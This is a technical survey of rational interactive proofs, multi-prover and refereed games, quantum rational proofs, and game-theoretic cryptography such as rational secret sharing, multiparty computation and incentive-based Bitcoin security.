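The prover runs the program and sends the final snapshot, which contains the answer. The verifier knows the first snapshot and asks for the one halfway through. It then tosses a coin to choose the first or second half of the run, asks for the snapshot in the middle of that half, and repeats this until one step remains. The verifier pays a fixed sum if that step follows the program's rules and nothing otherwise.

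If the final snapshot is wrong, at least one of the two halves contains an illegal step, so the verifier has at least an even chance of picking such a half in each round. The same holds in Campanelli and Gennaro's earlier protocol for circuits. For a program of about a million ($2^{20}$) steps, 20 rounds of questioning expose a wrong answer with probability at least $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. A prover paid a dollar therefore loses, on average, at least about a millionth of a dollar by lying. The verifier's time is proportional to $S \log n$ for any polynomial-time program, and the proof needs no cryptographic assumption.

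As a classical proof, this would be close to worthless. Campanelli and Gennaro describe a prover that answers at random until the end and then computes a single legal step, which fails only if the verifier's last check involves the start of the run. To reduce the chance of accepting a false claim to one-third, the verifier would have to repeat the questioning about 1.15 million times, which is more work than running the program. The rational verifier asks its 20 questions once. (With further assumptions, including that the prover plans its computing before the questions begin, pay is also proportional to work.)

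Programs that toss coins need one more message. The verifier sends a short random string, which Noam Nisan's generator stretches into all the coin tosses the program uses. With those tosses fixed, the program is deterministic and the same questioning works. Occasionally the string is bad, and then even an honest prover gives the wrong answer.

### What the verifier saves, and what it gives up

In the table, the gap is again per dollar of budget, and $n$ is the length of the input.

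| Problems | Rounds | Verifier's time | Gap | Cryptographic assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TC0, with $d$ layers and up to $n$ inputs per gate | $d$ | $\log n$ per round | About $1/n^{2d}$ | None |
| NC1 | 1 | Polylogarithmic | Noticeable | Private information retrieval |
| NC, with a rational sumcheck | Polylogarithmic | Polylogarithmic | Noticeable | None |
| P, with a rational sumcheck | 1 | Polylogarithmic | Noticeable | Fully homomorphic encryption |
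| Polynomial time $T$ and memory $S$ | $\log n$ | $S \log n$ | About $1/T$ | None |
| NC, classical proof | Polylogarithmic | $n$ times a polylogarithmic factor | No payment, sound against every prover | None |

The main saving is the factor $n$, which matters most when the input is a huge database and the answer is a short summary of it. The verifier still needs a reliable way to look up individual entries. If the prover stores the only copy of the database, the prover can change the one entry that the verifier asks for.

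Classical proofs for programs with little memory have improved as well, but their verifiers still read the whole input. *More Verifier Efficient Interactive Protocols for Bounded Space* (Cook, 2023) reduces the verifier's time to roughly $S \log T + n$, but the prover may need $2^{O(S)}$ steps. That is more than polynomial for a memory of $(\log n)^2$ bits, whereas Campanelli and Gennaro's prover only runs the program. *Doubly-Efficient Interactive Arguments for Bounded-Space from One-Way Functions* (Rothblum) keeps the prover's work polynomial in $T$, and the verifier's time is about $(S + n)$ times a polylogarithmic factor. The protocol is sound only against provers of limited power, but it assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. This is among the weakest assumptions in cryptography.

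So a client that has time to read its input once can often have soundness against malicious provers too. Without that time, it has to trust that the prover wants the money and, for most protocols in the table, that the prover cares about very small amounts.

### Short messages and quantum computers

Fast verification also limits how much the prover can send, and requiring a noticeable gap as well restricts the problems that a rational proof can handle. Campanelli and Gennaro show that if every NP problem had a rational proof with polylogarithmic communication and a noticeable gap, then randomized algorithms could solve all of NP in quasi-polynomial time, such as $n^{\log n}$. The algorithm would try every possible conversation, estimate the average payment for each from random samples, and take the answer from the one with the highest estimate. Most theorists doubt that all NP problems can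 be solved this quickly.

The same difficulty arises when the prover has a quantum computer and the verifier does not. BQP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. Morimae and Nishimura (2018) show in *Rational proofs for quantum computing* that the prover needs to send only one bit, its answer. Every problem in BQP is in PP, so the verifier can pay for this bit as in the one-bit protocol for majority questions. The prover needs only a quantum computer, not the ability to solve every problem in PP, and it does no work beyond the original computation.

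A second protocol lets the verifier buy estimates of how likely a quantum circuit is to produce each of a small number of results. The verifier picks one of these results at random and follows a random path through the circuit and back. At each Hadamard gate, which puts a quantum bit into an equal mixture of 0 and 1, it tosses a coin for the new value and keeps track of a plus or minus sign. If the path returns to its starting point, the verifier pays two dollars plus the Brier score of the prover's forecast for a plus sign, or two dollars minus the score for a minus sign. For any other path it pays two dollars. On average, the signs cancel as they do in the quantum computation, so the prover earns most by forecasting accurately. But the score's contribution to the average payment is multiplied by $1/2^h$, where $h$ is the number of Hadamard gates. With 100 of them, even a very inaccurate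 forecast lowers the prover's average payment by less than $10^{-29}$ dollars.

Both protocols have exponentially small gaps. If the one-bit protocol had a noticeable gap, the verifier could estimate the average payment for each of the two possible bits by sampling and pick the one with the higher average. Classical computers could then solve every problem in BQP, and the verifier would not need a quantum prover. Morimae and Nishimura show that a longer message doesn't help either, because one-message proofs with a noticeable gap stay within the third level of the polynomial hierarchy, which theorists don't expect to contain BQP. Urmila Mahadev's protocol does let a classical verifier check a quantum computation against a dishonest prover, assuming quantum computers cannot solve the learning with errors problem. No one yet knows whether several rounds would allow a rational proof with a noticeable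 gap and a prover that has only a quantum computer.

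## Several provers, cooperating or competing

A rational proof with one prover cannot go beyond PSPACE, even with polynomially many rounds and a prover that cares about even the smallest loss. Azar and Micali left open whether several provers could do more. Chen and colleagues showed that, assuming PSPACE and NEXP differ, several provers can do more if they cannot communicate with each other once the questions begin.

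### Why the verifier separates the provers

Suppose a short program generates a formula with $2^{300}$ variables. The formula is a list of clauses, each restricting three variables, and an assignment satisfies it if it makes every clause true. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is as hard as any problem in NEXP.

The assignment is too long to send, so the verifier picks one clause at random and asks a prover for the values of its three variables. A single prover can reply with three values that make this clause true, even if no assignment satisfies the whole formula. The verifier therefore picks one of the three variables at random, asks a second prover for its value, and compares the two replies. The second prover doesn't know which clause the variable came from, so its possible replies form one fixed assignment. If the formula is unsatisfiable, this assignment makes at least one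 clause false. When the verifier picks such a clause, the first prover must either give values that make it false or contradict the second prover on at least one variable.

With so many clauses, the verifier would almost never pick a false one. Babai, Fortnow and Lund solved this problem in 1991 by having the provers encode the assignment so that any error spreads through the whole encoding. The verifier can then catch a false claim with constant probability. The three researchers proved that MIP, the class of problems with a classical multi-prover proof, equals NEXP.

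### A safe payment and a gamble

Chen and colleagues treat the provers as a team that receives one payment and can agree on a strategy beforehand. The payment is split into shares fixed in advance, which may be unequal, so every prover wants the total to be as large as possible. Chen and colleagues mention marketplaces such as Mechanical Turk, where customers often check one worker's answer against another's, so workers who have never met have to give matching answers, as if they were a team.

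The protocol for NEXP has three steps.

1. The first prover announces "yes" or "no", and the verifier adopts this as its answer.
2. If the announcement is "no", the verifier pays 50 cents and stops.
3. If it is "yes", the verifier runs a classical two-prover proof of the claim. It pays one dollar if it accepts the proof and nothing if it rejects.

If the true answer is "yes", the team can always pass the check and earn a dollar, so it loses 50 cents by saying "no". If the true answer is "no", the team passes the check with probability at most 1/3. It can then expect at most 33 cents for saying "yes", which is 17 cents less than the 50 cents it would get for saying "no". The utility gap is therefore at least 1/6 of a dollar, however large the formula. The payments still reward the truth if honest provers pass the check only two-thirds of the time, since 67 cents is more than 50.

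These payments are the same as in the earlier protocol for satisfiability, but cross-examination replaces the certificate, and the verifier still has to trust a "no" answer.

### "No" as easily as "yes"

The verifier can settle the opposite question, whether the huge formula is unsatisfiable, just by swapping "yes" and "no" in the announcement. The payments and the gap stay the same. This swap does not work in classical multi-prover proofs, because the verifier must be able to check every claim it accepts. If classical proofs could also prove every "no" answer to an NEXP problem, NEXP would equal coNEXP, the class of problems obtained by reversing the answers. Most theorists believe that these classes differ.

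Paying two provers lets the verifier decide every problem in coNEXP as well as those in NEXP, even with a constant gap, whereas paying one prover over polynomially many rounds added no new problems.

### Provers that choose what to forecast

The classical check in step 3 takes a large, though polynomial, amount of work. Chen and colleagues also give a protocol that uses Brier's rule instead, in which the verifier's work is roughly proportional to the length of the problem's description. The first prover reports how many clauses of the huge formula the team's assignment satisfies, and must say "yes" if and only if it reports that all of them are satisfied. The verifier picks two random clauses, asks the first prover for all six values in them, and asks the second prover for one of the six. It then sets the payment as follows.

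- If the provers disagree about the value that both supplied, the team loses a dollar.
- If they agree but the values make the first clause false, the team gets nothing.
- Otherwise, the verifier treats the reported fraction of satisfied clauses as a forecast of whether the second clause is true. It pays by Brier's rule, on the usual scale from zero to two dollars, and divides the amount by 11.

In the counting protocol, the formula determined the fraction that the prover had to report. Here the team chooses the assignment, so it also chooses what it will have to forecast. An honest forecast earns most under Brier's rule when the outcome is certain. This favors an assignment that satisfies every clause, but an assignment that satisfies none would do equally well. The first clause removes this second option. If the assignment satisfies a fraction $p$ of the clauses, an honest team can expect

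$$\frac{p\,\bigl(2 - 2p(1-p)\bigr)}{11}$$

dollars, which rises steadily from zero at $p=0$ to $2/11$ at $p=1$. The team therefore does best to satisfy as many clauses as it can and report the true fraction.

The divisor must be large enough to deter inconsistent answers. If the first prover departs from the team's assignment on one of six variables, the verifier notices with probability at least 1/6. The team can then expect at most $-\frac{1}{6} + \frac{5}{6}\cdot\frac{2}{11}$ dollars, which is just below zero. With a divisor of 10, this bound would be zero.

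The simpler check reduces the gap. The team earns almost as much for an assignment that fails only one clause as for one that satisfies them all, so its loss from a wrong answer can be exponentially small. Chen and colleagues leave open whether a protocol for NEXP can be this efficient and also have a noticeable gap.

### Three classes for three sizes of gap

A verifier with several NEXP questions can put them all to the same team and pay the average of the prices. Lying about one of $k$ questions then costs the team at least $17/k$ cents. Chen and colleagues prove that the size of the gap determines exactly which problems a team can handle.

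- With a constant gap, a team can handle the problems in P with a constant number of parallel NEXP queries.
- With a polynomial gap, it can handle the problems in P with polynomially many parallel NEXP queries.
- With an exponentially small gap, it can handle the problems in EXP with parallel NP queries. EXP is the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, and the queries may themselves be exponentially long. This is the full class MRIP.

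The limits follow from the same search through payment intervals used for one prover. A team's strategy is a table of each prover's reply to every possible series of messages. The table is exponentially long, so it can serve as a certificate for an NEXP question.

The hardest part of the third result is stopping the team from changing the questions. An exponential-time calculation produces the questions, and the verifier has to rely on the provers for the calculation's intermediate results. Since a true "yes" pays twice as much as a true "no", the team might falsify the calculation to get more questions whose answer is "yes".

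Chen and colleagues lay out the whole calculation as an exponentially large circuit. The verifier picks an ordinary gate or a question at random, with each equally likely to be chosen. For a gate, it gets the values from one prover and has another prover confirm one of them. It pays one small unit if the gate is correct and takes one away if it is incorrect. For a question, an honest team earns one unit when the answer is "no" and two when it is "yes". The team could gain a unit by replacing a "no" question with a "yes" question, but each question has its own part of the circuit, so the change requires at least one incorrect gate that affects no other question. On average, that gate loses the team twice as much as the new question can gain.

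### Two provers and three rounds

Two provers and three rounds are enough for all three classes, counting messages in each direction as a separate round. The provers send their answers, the verifier asks its questions, and the provers reply. If the provers spoke only once, the protocol would be no better than one with a single prover, because they could agree on everything beforehand.

With a constant or polynomial gap, the verifier runs all the cross-examinations in parallel, using new coin tosses for each, and the gap stays about the same. For an exponentially small gap, Chen and colleagues have the first prover play every part in a longer proof and write out the whole conversation. At the same time, the verifier sends the second prover a random string. The string rarely matches the messages that one of the original provers would have seen, but when it does, the verifier can compare the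 two provers' replies. The protocol in an earlier version of the paper took five rounds because the verifier waited for the conversation before questioning the second prover. Sending a random string instead saves two rounds but makes the gap exponentially small, even if it was large in the original proof.

So a team, unlike a single prover, loses nothing when the number of rounds is constant.

A second prover can also shorten the messages when the verifier runs in logarithmic time. With one prover, such a verifier needs a polynomially long message to handle all the problems in P with parallel NP queries. *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees* shows that with two provers, logarithmically many bits in total are enough. If the parties may exchange only a constant number of bits, a second prover doesn't let the verifier handle any more problems.

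### Provers with separate payments

A customer who hires two companies pays each of them, and each company cares only about its own income. Chen, McCauley and Singh (2017), in *Rational Proofs with Non-Cooperative Provers*, study this case. Their protocol for NEXP is almost the same as before. Each prover gets 50 cents if the first one announces "no". If it announces "yes", each gets a dollar when the classical check succeeds and loses a dollar when it fails. A false "yes" therefore brings each prover an average loss of at least 33 cents. (The paper gives the gap as 5/6 of a dollar. That is the cost of a false "yes", but a false "no" costs only 50 cents.)

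Rational provers' behavior is harder to predict when each prover is paid separately. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. Suppose the true answer is "yes", but the second prover plans to send nonsense if the verifier questions it. The first prover then does best to announce "no", because after a "yes" the check would fail and cost it a dollar. The second prover never has to send the nonsense, so it loses nothing by planning this. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium in which the verifier gets the wrong answer.

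Game theorists call such a plan an empty threat, because the second prover would not want to carry it out if questioned by the verifier. They usually rule out empty threats by requiring an equilibrium in every part of the game that can stand alone as a separate game. This rule, called subgame perfection, has little effect here because few parts of the game can stand alone. The provers don't see each other's messages, so a prover's best choice often depends on events it did not observe.

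Another concept, sequential equilibrium, gives each player beliefs about the events it did not see. For situations that never arise if everyone follows the equilibrium, it derives these beliefs by supposing that players make mistakes with a probability that shrinks to zero. Chen and colleagues consider this artificial, and quote David Kreps, one of the concept's inventors, as saying that "rather a lot of bodies are buried in this definition".

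They require instead that in such a situation a prover's plan be the best one whatever the prover believes has happened. They call this a strong sequential equilibrium. Some games have no such equilibrium, but the verifier designs the game and can ensure that it has one. It is also easier to check whether given strategies form a strong sequential equilibrium, which takes time polynomial in the size of the game, than whether they belong to a sequential equilibrium, which is NP-hard.

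A game may still have several strong sequential equilibria. Chen and colleagues work backward from the end of the conversation and keep only the equilibria that are at least as good as the alternatives for every prover still acting. A protocol qualifies if at least one equilibrium remains and every remaining one gives the verifier the right answer. In the example, both provers earn a dollar after a true "yes" if they answer the check properly, which rules out the plan to send nonsense.

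The last step assumes that the provers expect each other to settle on the equilibrium that is best for all of them, but a cautious prover might not expect this. If it believes the other will answer properly with probability $\pi$ and otherwise make the check fail, it expects $\pi - (1-\pi)$ dollars from a true "yes". This is more than the safe 50 cents only if $\pi$ is above 3/4.

### Questions that depend on earlier answers

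Separate payments help when each question depends on the answers to earlier ones. Suppose the verifier has ten such questions and the true answer to each is "no". A false "yes" to the first would lead to nine different questions, all with the true answer "yes". If the team receives the average of the prices, it earns 50 cents by answering honestly and at least 90 cents by lying about the first question, even if the check always exposes the lie.

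The verifier could remove the temptation, as before, by shrinking the later payments. Since a lie may cost as little as 1/6 of the payment for a question, each payment would have to be a seventh of the one before. By the 100th question, the payment would be about $2 \times 10^{-84}$ dollars, and the loss from lying would be too small to notice.

Chen and colleagues use three provers with separate payments. The lead prover sends its final answer and its answers to all the questions. If the final answer doesn't follow from the others, the lead prover loses a dollar. Otherwise the verifier asks the other two provers one question, chosen at random, and pays them by the price list for NEXP. The lead prover gets a dollar if its answer to that question agrees with theirs and nothing if it doesn't.

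In the example, an honest lead prover is certain to receive its dollar. If it lies about the first question, it expects only 90 cents, because the verifier picks that question one time in ten. The better-paid questions would benefit only the other two provers, who cannot influence which questions arise.

With a polynomial gap, provers with separate payments can therefore handle all the problems in P with NEXP queries, including queries that depend on earlier answers. With a constant or an exponentially small gap, they can handle only the same problems as a team, because letting queries depend on earlier answers makes no difference there. When a machine asks three yes-or-no questions in turn, there are at most seven that could come up, and it can ask all seven in parallel. An exponential-time machine can ask every question of polynomial length. But with 100 questions in turn, as many as $2^{100}-1$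 could come up, too many for a polynomial-time machine to ask at once. Nobody has proved that separate payments enlarge the class when the gap is polynomial. If EXP equaled NEXP, the classes for teams and for separately paid provers with this gap would both equal EXP.

### Provers with opposed interests

In a refereed game, one prover tries to convince the verifier that the answer is "yes" and the other that it is "no", and whatever one wins, the other loses. *Short Quantum Games* compares the verifier to a referee who enforces the rules and announces the winner. The proposal that two AI systems should debate before a human judge has the same form.

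An opponent can help the verifier find an error. In a refereed game, the opponent chooses which half of the run to examine next, whereas the rational proof for a long program left that choice to a coin toss. If the first prover has lied, the opponent can always choose a half that contains an illegal step, so for a program of a million steps, 20 rounds are certain to expose the lie. The opponent loses if the first prover has told the truth, because every step is then legal.

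Both provers can hear everything in this game, and such games cover PSPACE. The verifier can do more by questioning the provers privately. Feige and Kilian proved that one round of private questions and replies is enough for exactly the problems in PSPACE, and that polynomially many rounds cover EXP. According to *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* (2010), earlier algorithms for zero-sum games show that these games cannot go beyond EXP, so the class is EXP and not NEXP. The exact classes for fixed numbers of turns above two were still unknown, according to *Parallel approximation of min-max problems* (2010).

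Competing provers give the verifier less power than cooperating provers do, if EXP and NEXP differ. The best strategies for two competing provers can be computed in time polynomial in the size of the game, which is exponential in the length of the input. No comparably fast method is known for cooperating provers that receive different questions, because each prover's best reply depends on what the others would say to questions it never sees.

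### When provers collude

Provers might collude by talking during the proof or by sharing their earnings afterward. The table shows how each arrangement holds up.

| Arrangement | The provers can talk during the proof | The provers share their earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Team with one payment | Fails | Holds, since they share already |
| Separate payments | Fails | Can fail |
| Refereed game | Holds while their interests stay opposed | Fails |

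If the provers on a team can talk to each other, the two-prover check no longer works. In the simple check of the huge formula, the first prover picks three values that make the clause true and tells the second prover what to say. The team can then announce "yes" for every formula and collect a dollar each time. Chen and colleagues note that if every prover sees every message, the team is no more useful to the verifier than a single prover. Two provers paid separately would coordinate in the same way, since both earn more when the check succeeds. In a refereed game, by contrast, a prover gains nothing by helping its opponent.

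Keeping the provers in separate rooms may not be enough if they share entangled quantum particles. The particles cannot carry messages, but provers who measure them can give answers that match more often than any plan made in advance would allow. Ito and Vidick (2012) proved that, with a suitable protocol, a verifier can still check every problem in NEXP when the provers share entanglement. The same payments of 50 cents, one dollar and nothing would then make the truth most profitable for an entangled team.

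The protocol with a lead prover can fail when the provers share their earnings. In the example with ten questions, the three provers together earn $2 if they are honest. If the lead prover lies about the first question, together they earn $1 when the verifier picks that question and $3 when it picks any other, or $2.80 on average. Raising the lead prover's payment does not help, because the other two can cover for the lie by repeating it, which costs them at most $3 in one case out of ten and gains them $1 in the other nine.

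In a refereed game with a one-dollar prize, the verifier pays out a dollar whichever side wins. Two provers who agree to split the prize lose nothing by giving the verifier a wrong answer, so a one-cent bribe is enough to decide the outcome. *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees* therefore lists at least one honest prover as a requirement of refereed games. Provers who share a payment under the price list for NEXP would want a bribe of at least 17 cents to give a wrong answer.

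## Self-interested parties in cryptography

Eight years before Azar and Micali introduced their rational prover, cryptographers began to ask what happens to their protocols when every party is self-interested. Classical protocols protect honest parties against malicious ones, and most work only if enough parties are honest. A protocol for rational parties doesn't need anyone to be honest, but it protects only against deviations that benefit whoever deviates. Katz points out in *Bridging Game Theory and Cryptography* that neither model is stronger than the other.

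### Heirs who keep silent

*Realistic versus Rational Secret Sharing* (2019) illustrates the problem with a story about a pot of gold. The owner hides the gold and divides the secret of its location among his heirs, so that they can find it only if enough of them cooperate.

Adi Shamir's secret-sharing scheme does this with a polynomial. Suppose there are two heirs and the location is the number 5. A dealer picks a random line that has height 5 at $x=0$, such as $5+3x$. One heir gets the height at $x=1$, which is 8, and the other gets the height at $x=2$, which is 11. The two points determine the line and therefore the secret. A single point leaves every secret possible, because some line connects it to any height at $x=0$. (The real scheme calculates modulo a prime, so that one share gives no information.) To require three heirs, the dealer uses a parabola instead of a line.

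Shamir's scheme assumes that enough heirs will hand over their shares. Halpern and Teague (2004), in *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation*, assume instead that each heir cares only about who learns the secret. Each wants above all to learn it, and secondarily wants as few others as possible to learn it. The dealer signs the shares, so an heir cannot forge one and can only send the real share or stay silent. All the heirs send simultaneously.

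Under these assumptions, no heir has a reason to send. An heir already has its own share, so whether it learns the secret depends on what the others send, and it can't influence that. Sending can only help the others. Game theorists say that silence "weakly dominates" sending, because it is never worse and is sometimes better. For example, if every share is needed and everyone else sends, the silent heir gets the gold alone.

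### A secret that appears at random

Adding more rounds doesn't help if everyone knows when the last one will come. Suppose a protocol lasts at most ten rounds. Nobody can punish silence in the tenth, so nobody sends anything useful then. The ninth round is therefore the last one that matters, and the same reasoning applies to it, and so on back to the first. Halpern and Teague prove this by deleting all weakly dominated strategies, then all those that become weakly dominated as a result, and so on. In any protocol with a known time limit, no strategy that reveals useful information survives.

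The remedy is to hide which round is the real one. Gordon and Katz (2006), in *Rational Secret Sharing, Revisited*, give a simple version.

1. At the start of each round, the dealer hands out new shares. With probability $\beta$ they are shares of the real secret, and otherwise they are shares of a fake one. An heir can't tell the difference from its own share.
2. All the heirs send their shares at once and reconstruct a value. The dealer picks fakes from a set of numbers that everyone knows can't be the secret, so the heirs recognize a fake at this point and go on to the next round.
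3. If an heir keeps silent and the others can't recover the real secret without it, they never send anything again.

Let $U^+$ be what an heir gains by learning the secret alone, $U$ what it gains if everyone learns it, and $U^-$ what it gets if nobody does. With two heirs, one that keeps silent learns the secret alone with probability $\beta$ and otherwise never learns it. Sending is the better choice if

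$$U > \beta U^+ + (1-\beta)U^-.$$

Suppose the pot is worth \$100,000 and two heirs who both find it will split it. Then $U^+$ is \$100,000, $U$ is \$50,000 and $U^-$ is zero. With $\beta = 0.4$, an heir who stays silent expects \$40,000, so sending is better. The real secret takes 2.5 rounds to appear on average. With $\beta = 0.6$, an heir would expect \$60,000 from silence, so the protocol would fail. If the secret is instead a design worth \$100,000 to a company that has it alone but only \$5,000 once a competitor has it too, $\beta$ must be below 1/20, and the companies need more than 20 rounds on average.

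The heirs must send simultaneously. If one could wait to see the other's share, it would, and so would the other.

Halpern and Teague's own repair works for three or more players. In each round, three players secretly toss coins that land heads with probability $\alpha$, then compute whether the number of heads is odd without revealing the coins. A player sends its share only if its own coin shows heads and the number is odd. It then knows that either all three coins show heads or only its own does. If it keeps silent, it alone learns the secret in the first case, but in the second the others notice and stop for good. With $\alpha = 1/4$, the chance of the first case is 1/10, so silence is as risky as in Gordon and Katz's protocol with $\beta = 1/10$. But it takes 64 rounds on average for all three coins to show heads, while Gordon and Katz's protocol needs only ten.

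Halpern and Teague also claimed that no protocol could work for two players. Gordon and Katz found that the proof tacitly assumes a dealer who always hands out shares of the real secret. They also showed that the dealer isn't needed after the start, because the heirs can run a classical secure computation that takes their original signed shares and produces new shares of either the real secret or a fake.

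### Computing together

In multiparty computation, several parties compute a function of their private inputs and learn nothing except the result. In the standard example, millionaires find out which of them is richest without revealing their fortunes. The result is like a shared secret, since each party may want to learn it and keep it from the others. Halpern and Teague show that rational parties can't compute a function that isn't constant using a protocol with a known time limit, and the standard protocols all have one. They propose running a standard protocol up to its last step, when every party holds a share of the result, and then revealing the result by randomized secret sharing.

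A party may also lie about its input. Suppose three parties with the bits 1, 0 and 1 want to know whether the number of ones is odd. If the first party claims to have a 0, the protocol wrongly outputs "odd". The first party knows to reverse this answer, but the other two believe it. Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz characterized the functions for which parties with these preferences would tell the truth even to a trusted party, and Halpern and Teague's protocol covers only those functions. Katz thinks this restriction is a mistake. He would instead compare a protocol with what rational parties would do if a trusted party did the computing, whether or not they would be truthful.

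Rational parties can also use joint computation to replace a mediator. Suppose two drivers meet at a one-lane bridge. If both wait, each gets 2. If one goes and the other waits, the one who goes gets 3 and the other gets 1. If both go, they crash and get nothing. In one equilibrium, each driver decides by tossing a separate coin and gets 1.5 on average. Now suppose a mediator picks one of the three outcomes without a crash at random and tells each driver only what to do. A driver told to go knows that the other will wait, so going is the best choice. A driver told to wait expects 1.5 either way, so has no reason to disobey. Each driver now gets 2 on average, and game theorists call this arrangement a correlated equilibrium.

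Katz describes how Dodis, Halevi and Rabin removed the mediator by having the drivers jointly compute the two recommendations. If the first driver gets its recommendation and quits before the second gets one, the second goes regardless. This leaves the first with at most 1, less than it would have expected from either recommendation. With more than two players, this may fail because the others can't tell whom to punish for quitting. *Achieving Irrational Correlated Equilibria without Mediator* (2025) uses a different approach to show that in any finite game with at least five players who know all the payoffs, free and non-binding conversation can replace the mediator for every correlated equilibrium. The players send each other random real numbers, which actual computers could only approximate.

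### Coalitions and side payments

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by deviating alone, but two players who deviate together might. In *Distributed computing meets game theory*, Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006) call an equilibrium "$k$-resilient" if no coalition of up to $k$ players can make any of its members better off by deviating. They prove that such equilibria exist for secret sharing and multiparty computation, as long as players would rather learn the information than not.

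Gordon and Katz report that their protocol resists coalitions in the same sense. Suppose three heirs would split the \$100,000 equally, and all three shares are needed. Two heirs who pool their shares still can't tell whether the round is real. If they withhold their shares from the third heir, each expects $\beta \times \$50{,}000$ instead of \$33,333, so they lose by withholding if $\beta$ is below 2/3. Deterring a single heir requires $\beta$ to be below 1/3, so any $\beta$ that deters one heir also deters two. Halpern and Teague's protocol is less robust in larger groups, because three leaders collect everyone else's shares and could reconstruct the secret among themselves.

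One objection to protocols for rational parties is that a player who gains from a deviation could pay others to join in. Katz lists several ways to define a coalition's gain, and one of them allows for such side payments by adding up the members' payoffs. Abraham and colleagues' definition already covers this case, because if no member can gain, the total can't rise, which leaves no surplus for side payments. The three separately paid provers in the protocol with a lead prover fail this test, since lying raised their total from \$2 to \$2.80. Even a $k$-resilient equilibrium doesn't protect against an outsider's bribe, because the bribe changes the payoffs.

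How large a coalition a protocol can resist depends on the task and the tools available. *Distributed Protocols for Leader Election* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2018) gives protocols for choosing a leader fairly in a network where everyone can talk to everyone. To resist coalitions of $k$ players, these protocols need more than $2k$ players in total without cryptography, but only more than $k$ with it. Ten players can therefore resist coalitions of up to four without cryptography and up to nine with it.

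### Rational, altruistic and malicious together

Resilience against coalitions doesn't protect players from someone who ignores incentives. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* gives the example of a group of bargainers who each get 2 if everyone stays. If anyone goes home, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get nothing. No coalition gains by leaving, but a single member who leaves anyway leaves the others with nothing if they stay. People also depart from narrow self-interest in helpful ways, such as sharing files on peer-to-peer networks that don't require it.

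Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005), in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, combine these types of behavior in one model for services that no single organization controls. BAR stands for Byzantine, altruistic and rational. Byzantine computers, which may be broken, misconfigured or malicious, can do anything. Altruistic ones follow the protocol even when doing so is against their interests, and rational ones deviate whenever it benefits them. Clement, Napper and colleagues, in *BAR Games*, require a protocol in this setting to keep its guarantees to everyone who isn't Byzantine and to make following it worthwhile for rational participants. Aiyer and colleagues built a backup service on these principles, in which users store each other's data. It tolerates some Byzantine users and any number of rational ones.

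*Fairness with an Honest Minority and a Rational Majority* (Ong, Parkes and colleagues, 2008) gives a two-round secret-sharing protocol in which everyone learns the secret with high probability if a small minority of the parties is honest. Halpern and Teague's impossibility result doesn't apply because it assumes that every party is rational.

### Putting a price on an attack

In *Rational Protocol Design*, Garay, Katz and colleagues (2013) treat an outside attacker, rather than the participants, as self-interested. They describe a game between a protocol designer and this attacker, who may take over some participants to try to break a property such as privacy or correctness.

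In one version, Garay and colleagues charge the attacker for every party it corrupts. Suppose an attacker can make a protocol with ten parties unfair only by corrupting at least five, at \$20,000 each, and would gain \$80,000. The attack is possible but would lose \$20,000, so a rational attacker doesn't attempt it. Classical theory counts an attack as a failure whatever it costs the attacker. On a standard network, it rules out general protocols that remain completely fair when half or more of the parties are corrupt. Designers who know the attacker's incentives can get around impossibility results like this. In *Byzantine Agreement with a Rational Adversary*, Groce, Katz and colleagues study how computers can agree on a value when some of them misbehave. They find that under natural assumptions about what the adversary wants, the classical requirement that fewer than half misbehave no longer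 holds.

Badertscher, Garay and colleagues, in *But Why Does It Work?*, apply the method to Bitcoin. Earlier proofs of Bitcoin's security assumed that honest participants control most of the computing power used for mining, the work of adding blocks to the ledger. This paper instead assumes that miners earn a reward for each block and pay for the work. Depending on the application, this assumption can replace that of an honest majority or leave it as a fallback. Psomas, Terzoglou and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Equilibria*, stress that a proof relying on an honest majority doesn't show that miners want to be honest, and they cite many known ways for miners to profit by departing from the rules.

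### Preferences found and preferences bought

Azar and Micali credit this literature with the idea of replacing a malicious party with a rational one. But in rational secret sharing, the parties already have preferences about who learns the secret, and the designer can only arrange the rounds so that parties with those preferences cooperate. In a rational proof, the verifier creates the relevant preference by paying the prover, who need not care whether the verifier learns the truth.

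The heirs' problem would also be easy to solve with money. A benefactor who paid \$51,000 for each signed share would make sending the best choice in a single round, because silence gains an heir at most \$50,000. The benefactor can check the signature before paying, whereas a verifier that asks for a count can't check the answer. (The same difficulty arises when clients pay companies to compute for them.)

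The two settings also differ in how much the designer has to know. To choose $\beta$, the designer needs at least a rough idea of how much each heir values having the secret alone. A verifier sets the payments itself, so it needs to know only that the prover wants money and that no other incentive outweighs the money the prover would lose by answering wrongly. With a single prover, the verifier also doesn't have to predict an equilibrium, since the prover's best choice doesn't depend on other players' choices.

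### Unknown preferences

Halpern and Teague acknowledge that their protocol depends on knowing the players' utilities, though not exactly, because any small enough $\alpha$ is safe. But choosing a safer value makes a protocol slower. In Gordon and Katz's protocol with two heirs, suppose that not learning the secret is worth nothing. Then $\beta = 1/100$ deters any heir who values learning the secret alone less than 100 times as much as sharing it, but the heirs need 100 rounds on average. No single $\beta$ works for all possible preferences. Abraham and colleagues partly address this, because their results still hold when a limited number of players have unexpected utilities.

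In *Privacy-preserving Nash Equilibrium Synthesis with Partially Ordered Temporal Objectives* (2025), a mediator looks for an equilibrium by asking two players questions about their preferences. Either player can stop when an answer would reveal something it wants to keep secret. If neither stops, the mediator finds an equilibrium or shows that none exists. This could help a designer who doesn't know what the players want, but only if the players are willing to answer.

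The general form of the preferences may also be wrong. *Realistic versus Rational Secret Sharing* points out that Halpern and Teague treat the secret as a rivalrous good, which is worth less to each person the more people have it. The password to a shared archive may not lose value this way, and colleagues who don't mind each other knowing it lose nothing by sending their shares. Katz noted that nearly all positive results up to his survey relied on Halpern and Teague's preferences.

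### Fragile equilibria

Even with the right preferences, the heirs may settle on a different equilibrium. An heir gains nothing by sending its share if no one else ever sends one, so it is always an equilibrium for every heir to send nothing. Gordon and Katz reply that, when every participating heir's share is needed, no heir prefers any other equilibrium of their protocol to the intended one. This gives the heirs a reason to choose it, but doesn't guarantee that they will.

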